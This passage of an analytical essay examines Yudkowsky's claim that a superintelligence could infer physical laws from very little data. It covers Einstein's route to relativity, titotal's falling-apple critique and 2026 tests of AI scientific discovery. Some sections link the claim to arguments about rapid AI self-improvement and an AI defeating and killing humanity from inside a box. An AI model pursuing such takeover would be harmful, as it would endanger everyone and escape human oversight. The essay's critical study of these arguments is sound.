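K is the complexity of the true process, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. If K is 1,000, the total can't exceed about 347. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the method will be off by that much on an average of at most about 35,000 digits, even if the stream never ends.

This is a remarkable guarantee for a method that starts with no knowledge of the process, but like the limit on wrong bets, it doesn't fix a point by which the predictions must be accurate. It also allows an error of 0.5 on every one of the first 1.4 × K digits. For a webcam, K has to cover everything that shapes the picture, including the room, the light and the camera as well as the law of gravity, so three frames may be too little data for the theorem to guarantee anything.

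The theorem also covers only prediction. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same motion for a falling apple, so a reasoner could predict the rest of the fall almost perfectly and still have no good reason to prefer Einstein's.

### Thinking speed in the story

Besides their skill with data, the humans in the story have much more time. Half a billion years pass for them while three days pass for the senders, a ratio of about 60 billion to one. One second for the senders is about 1,900 years on Earth. The grids, which arrive ten years apart on Earth, would be to the senders like frames of a film running at nearly 200 frames per second.

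The humans need skill with data to work out the senders' physics from a few pictures, but much of their success also depends on having enough time. If they lived at the senders' pace, they would have about five thousandths of a second for each frame. Readers who accept that the humans would outwit the senders may therefore be persuaded by the half a billion years, without having a firm view of how much four pictures contain.

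The ratio is also far beyond what Yudkowsky usually assumes about AI. In later work, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss minds that think 1,000 or 10,000 times faster than people. At 10,000 times human speed, ten years of thought would take almost nine hours. A machine that fast could still study a fixed set of data, but it could not do ten years' work between two video frames of a falling apple.

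### How the claim supports arguments about superintelligence

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected growth to come from the whole economy, with no single project contributing more than a small part. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a sudden jump was that humans use the experimental results they already have inefficiently. If he was right, an AI that became good enough at reasoning could immediately draw on the unused evidence in those results, without waiting for new experiments.

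Yudkowsky distinguished this from speed. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the same debate, he worked through what would happen if researchers ran on ever-faster computers, but wrote that considering only faster researchers leaves out the interesting part of the problem. He argued that a chimpanzee could not do in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five.

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the claim to address the objection that fast thinking is useless without fast sensors and fast hands. He granted that the objection holds for some fields. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still wait just as long for telescope time. But he pointed out that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, while particle accelerators and large telescopes run on full schedules. He inferred that most fields are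 limited by how fast people think, not by how fast their instruments work.

That is good evidence about what limits a field at present, but a field can run into a different limit once thinking becomes plentiful. Yudkowsky recognised this, noting that new instruments take much longer to build than new software takes to write, and that even a superintelligence might need a while to make advanced tools if it landed in the thirteenth century. He answered that the modern world already has huge stores of data and good laboratory equipment. He suggested picturing the AI as a whole civilisation in a locked box, drawing every possible inference from every bit, and he linked to the alien story. This section's claim gives his answer the premise that existing data would go a long way, so the waiting would not add up to much as seen from outside.

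The story has also spread to a wider audience. A transcript of Yudkowsky's February 2023 interview on Bankless, a podcast mostly about cryptocurrency, links to it. He argued there that an AI much smarter than humanity would kill everyone. The story supports the step from being smarter than humanity to defeating it, because it suggests that a mind inside a computer could understand the outside world from very little contact with it.

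In September 2024 the YouTube channel Rational Animations released an animated version, which Yudkowsky reviewed. It leaves out the webcam sentence and slows the humans down, so that a million years pass for them in about three hours of the senders' time, a ratio of roughly 3 billion to one. It still relies on both advantages together, and its premise is that people would notice the danger too late because they underestimate both.

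Yudkowsky and Soares returned to Einstein in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as an example of how much a person can deduce from few observations. Their online supplement *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* starts by conceding part of the objection. If a shopping trip takes two hours of travel by horse and one hour in the shop, a car ten times as fast cuts the trip from 3 hours to 1.2, which is only two and a half times faster. Similarly, minds that thought a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster.

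They then argue that thinking can reduce the need for experiments. A good enough reasoner may realise that old observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test, or run many rough tests at once and untangle the results. It may also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. They cite the Human Genome Project, which mapped most of the genome in its last two years and finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods.

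These are sensible ways to save time, and human engineers use them all. Engineers who build space probes plan far more than software developers do, since they can't keep launching new versions. But only the search for answers in old observations depends on the claim about data. Quicker or rougher tests are still experiments. A device that works whichever of ten guesses is right can make tests unnecessary, but its builders don't learn which guess that is. The genome project sped up because its researchers had better equipment and better methods, and they still had to collect the data.

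The supplement supports the claim itself with the example of general relativity. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the wait for the 1919 eclipse held up no real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. They put the wait at eight years, though Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. In their view, the rule that only new observations count is a crutch for a civilisation prone to hindsight and cheating. The argument about data therefore depends on the argument about method, because an AI can skip the wait for a test like the eclipse only if it can trust its own judgement of a theory that fits old results. Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 that people who reason ahead of the evidence can go badly wrong.

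*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for a similar premise without appealing to an ideal reasoner. It responds to the worry that AI has so far improved by training on ever more data, which can't go on forever. It argues that progress in AI software means getting the same abilities from less computing power and less data, so this progress could continue without a growing supply of data. It accepts that data shortages would slow progress. This premise is more modest than Yudkowsky's and easier to test, since researchers can measure how much data successive AI systems need to reach the same level. They have to measure data separately from computing power, because a method that saves one may not save the other.

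## The case that data and experiment set the pace, and the evidence

Critics of Yudkowsky's claim about data think observation and experiment limit discovery more than intelligence does. A recording can contain millions of bits and still hold nothing relevant to the question. In everyday scenes many causes act at once, so scientists build experiments that isolate one of them. Even when the data contain the answer, finding it among rival hypotheses takes computing power. The critics accept that a superintelligence would outpace people. titotal thought that, given the same information, it could work out the laws of physics "way, way faster" than humans did, but not without the experiments.

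### Einstein's route to general relativity

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence is Einstein. In *Einstein's Speed* he argued that Einstein found his theory of gravity by looking at the laws physicists already had, such as Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and asking what kind of law of gravity would match their character. He did not fit an equation to the motions of the planets. In Bayesian terms, evidence about other laws changed his prior for the law of gravity. Yudkowsky wrote that Einstein reasoned from his armchair for years without making a mistake that only new experiments could have corrected, and that he used the oddity in Mercury's orbit only to check the result.

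The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in a comment. In 1913 Einstein had convinced himself, through what he called the hole argument, that equations valid in every coordinate system could not determine the gravitational field uniquely. He stopped requiring his equations to be valid in every coordinate system and spent two years on a worse theory. According to Aaronson, one of the main reasons he returned to the right approach was that this theory predicted an effect on Mercury's orbit that was too small by a factor of two. Yudkowsky replied "Correction accepted" and added that Einstein "wasn't even close to being a Bayesian superintelligence."

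*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) retells the historian John Norton's account of Einstein's detour in these years. By early 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had found the right measure of curvature and had almost reached the final equations. They abandoned this approach because they wrongly concluded that its equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging. By the summer of 1915 Einstein knew that the replacement theory got Mercury's orbit wrong and could not handle rotation, and that his proof of its uniqueness had failed. That November he submitted four papers in four weeks, explaining Mercury's orbit on the 18th and presenting the finished equations on the 25th.

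Of those three failures, only the one over Mercury's orbit depended on observations, and those weren't new. Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had calculated in 1913 that the replacement theory gave about 18 seconds of arc per century, when astronomers needed about 43, and Einstein kept the theory anyway. The mistake that started the detour was in his reasoning, and a more careful thinker could have caught it without new observations. Aaronson's correction therefore shows that Einstein's reasoning wasn't faultless, but it doesn't show that general relativity had to wait for new data.

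A later commenter described how observation nearly contradicted Einstein. Before 1915 he predicted the wrong amount of bending for starlight near the Sun, but several eclipse expeditions failed to test the figure for unrelated reasons. By 1919, when he was famously confident, he had corrected the prediction, which he had once believed just as sincerely.

Yudkowsky's defence holds in a weaker form. He told another reader that the set of possible theories had not started out small, and that narrowing it took real work. A reader answered that other people had done most of that work, by establishing principles such as the conservation of energy and developing the geometry of curved spaces. Both are partly right. Einstein saw that these ideas belonged together when few others did, but he was also drawing on centuries of observation. Loránd Eötvös, for example, had checked to about one part in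 a billion that an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration, and Einstein built his theory on that fact.

Einstein's case is good evidence that existing data can support a theory before anyone has thought of it, and that better reasoning can find the theory sooner. It is much weaker evidence that a reasoner could find such a theory with only a little data in total. Einstein also spent his last three decades looking for a unified theory in much the same way and never found one.

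### The falling apple

titotal examined the webcam sentence in the 2023 essay *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*. titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that three frames of a falling apple would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that a frame of an apple and a frame of grass would give general relativity a decent probability. Yudkowsky's wording was more cautious. But titotal argued that merely writing down the equations would be no achievement, since a monkey at a typewriter could do that.

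The essay concedes that two frames of a turning apple might reveal that solid objects exist in three dimensions, and a third might show that they accelerate. After that, each frame adds less because it mostly repeats the earlier ones.

Gravity is harder. Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, but two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract with a force of two or three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. On video, the two apples would fall side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

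The webcam does show things speeding up as they fall, but that has many possible explanations. The camera could be inside an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could exert the same pull on everything. To prefer Newton's explanation, the machine would have to assume an unseen object some 10^25 times as massive as the apple. It also couldn't detect that gravity weakens with distance, because the Earth's pull changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall. The differences between Newton's theory and Einstein's are even smaller.

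titotal then revealed that both sample pictures were computer graphics, made without either theory of gravity. Nobody could have derived the laws from them.

In the best reply, a commenter argued that since the frames can't separate Newton's theory from Einstein's, the ranking depends on which is simpler. Einstein's equations fit on one line for anyone who knows the mathematics of curved spaces, and a superintelligence might find that mathematics as natural as people find flat geometry. titotal objected that relativity takes far more code to simulate. The commenter answered that this confuses how long a law takes to state with how long it takes to compute.

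titotal eventually granted that general relativity might be the simplest theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism. A machine with three frames would not know those things. The commenter, for their part, declined to defend the three-frame claim and said it might be an overstatement. They had ended up close together, with the disagreement reduced to how much physics one can get from a picture of an apple by other routes.

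Some readers suggested that a machine might use shadows, reflections and colours to work towards Maxwell's equations and then relativity. But for each pixel, a webcam records only the total light that passes through each of three coloured filters, which isn't enough to recover a full spectrum. Others suggested that only certain physical laws allow apples and camera-builders to exist. That is a clue, but a machine would have to work out which laws allow chemistry and life before it could use it.

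Another difficulty is that a program that predicts the pictures needs bridge rules as well as the laws of physics. These rules describe the camera, the apple, the planet and where they all are. One commenter estimated that they would be much longer than the laws, so an ideal reasoner looking for the shortest complete program might accept more complicated laws if they made the bridge rules shorter. Another guessed that the bridge rules might take about a megabyte, which a few images could supply. Neither had written the program, and most of the data in a picture has nothing to do with gravity.

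The search may also be impossible in practice. A commenter reported that Yudkowsky puts the laws of physics at about 500 bits. There are about 3 × 10^150 strings of that length, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could try them all. Testing even one candidate can take too long, because ordinary computers cannot simulate most quantum systems in a reasonable time. A defender answered that a clever machine would look for symmetries and other shortcuts instead of simulating every theory. People do this too, and it is much of what Einstein did. But the argument then depends on how good the shortcuts are, which can't be worked out from the number of bits.

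A 2022 LessWrong contest recreated the alien message on a small scale by asking readers to work out what an unexplained binary file represented. One reader who solved it applied the same approach to titotal's pictures. The solver thought a machine could notice that the three colour channels measure related things, then try to reconstruct the shape of the scene and the light source. If it could recover enough of the spectrum, it might recognise the glow of a hot body or the dark lines left by hydrogen. If not, the solver thought it would learn little more. The solver agreed that these pictures would not yield general relativity. The contest supports the modest part of Yudkowsky's story, that patient reasoners can find structure in data without being told the format, although the solver already had a lifetime's knowledge of how people make files.

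titotal has the better of the argument about three frames. A machine might well have general relativity in mind when it saw the apple, but only because it had already explored the mathematics and judged the theory simple. The apple would have contributed almost nothing.

### Rediscovering old physics

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity. He offered this as a test of artificial general intelligence, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, but it would also test data efficiency, since the AI would get no new experimental results. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, proposed a broader version, in which a committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough and the AI receives a curated collection of what people knew beforehand.

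The independent researcher Michael Hla has tried something similar with a language model that has 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. He trained it on text from before 1900 and gave it clues such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. 张佳欣 (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026) described the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons, but it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

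Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Hla's model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, acknowledges that the standard version was trained on some text from after 1900, so he also trained a stricter one. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports the same problem with a 13-billion-parameter model meant to be trained only on text from before 1931. Despite filtering, the model learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. An earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president and list his legislation. A model that had learned relativity from later text could appear to discover it.

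These historical models are also far weaker than the best AI systems of 2026. In April, talkie's developers were still working towards a model at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Frontier models do well on physics tests. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere checked 250 model answers that had been marked wrong on such tests and found only 12 real physics errors. On corrected tests the scores reached 94%. But relativity appears many times in these models' training data, so they can't be used for Hassabis's test. We can therefore infer little from Hla's negative result about what a stronger system could do with the same evidence.

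Present training methods are far from Yudkowsky's ideal. The language model talkie learned from 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, which is dozens of times more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet it is a much worse physicist than Einstein was.

More data of the same kind may not fix this. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. Zhang Jiaxin reports that the model never found the single law behind them, and instead behaved as though each system had its own, incorrect law of gravity. Since the data contained the answer, this supports Yudkowsky's view that a learner can waste evidence, though it doesn't show how little evidence a better learner would need.

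### Can language models make the jump?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks AI has a more basic problem than wasting data. He distinguishes abduction, which invents an explanation for something puzzling, from induction, which finds patterns in many examples, and deduction, which works out what follows from given premises. He thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if it were given Einstein's assumptions, but that it could not invent them. Einstein got the crucial one by imagining a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. Newton's theory made almost no errors, so a system that improves by reducing its errors would have had no reason to replace it. Zahavy proposes giving AI simulated worlds in which it can act and run thought experiments.

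Zahavy's history supports Yudkowsky on one point, since both hold that Einstein made his discovery without much new data. They differ on whether a machine could do the same. Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump is stronger than his evidence. He concedes that an AI could notice the conflict between Newton's physics and Maxwell's constant speed of light, and a conflict between theories can prompt a search just as an experimental error can. One person's report of how an idea came to him also doesn't show that it couldn't have come another way.

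Mullainathan has partly answered this. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the model introduced small new abstractions and didn't simply search by brute force. He added that it still combined ideas from the existing literature, unlike Einstein's leap. Zahavy can also accept this example more easily because it comes from mathematics, and he limits his proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences.

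### Experiments in invented worlds

Researchers can avoid memorised answers by inventing the laws that an AI has to discover. The British research funding agency ARIA did this with its Albert Benchmark, described in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). Albert is a set of AI agents that repeatedly propose hypotheses, choose an experiment and run it on simulated instruments, for up to 24 hours. ARIA placed it in five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth.

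Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5, but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal relationships world, it found every rule with Gemini and missed one with GPT-5.5. It found no more than three of the five rules in the physics, ecology and genetics worlds with either model. These are each model's best scores from three attempts, and ARIA did not subtract points for wrong rules. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

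This is decent evidence that AI can discover unfamiliar rules when it can experiment. It doesn't show that the models needed few experiments, because the benchmark counts only the rules they found. A second ARIA test comes closer to measuring data efficiency, because Albert had to find a good mixture of 40 compounds and each experiment lowered its score. Letting the models write their own software, or keep notes on strategy between runs, helped surprisingly little.

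Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, asked three models to infer the rules of invented worlds without experiments. For each world, the models read 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of what happens there, then had to infer the rules, restate them precisely and predict new cases. They passed 6 of 15 runs in a world where force was proportional to speed instead of acceleration, and 6 of 15 in a world that followed Aristotle's physics. They passed none in a more complicated world where several kinds of thing decay.

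In that last world, the models nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics. When they reviewed their own work, they missed the error in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained one. This test is the most relevant of these to learning from little data, and the models did poorly on it. The strong priors that help them with real physics hurt them here. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the scores don't show a permanent limit.

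### Fast thinking with the data already in hand

AI has had its most spectacular successes in problems that require no experiments. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the standard equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, equivalent to roughly a century of work for one agent running without a break. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

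Whoever deserves the credit, the result is strong evidence of how much calendar time many fast reasoners can save when a computer can check each step. It doesn't show how much observation a reasoner needs, because a mathematician has all the relevant information from the start.

A biological result from the same month falls between the two claims. Anthropic said that about 950 of its Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. The data already existed, so the result supports Yudkowsky's view that stored observations contain unpublished discoveries. It is weaker evidence that people had overlooked this particular discovery. CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that a researcher who had worked in Copenhagen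 called it essentially the same as an unpublished finding by a team there. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do.
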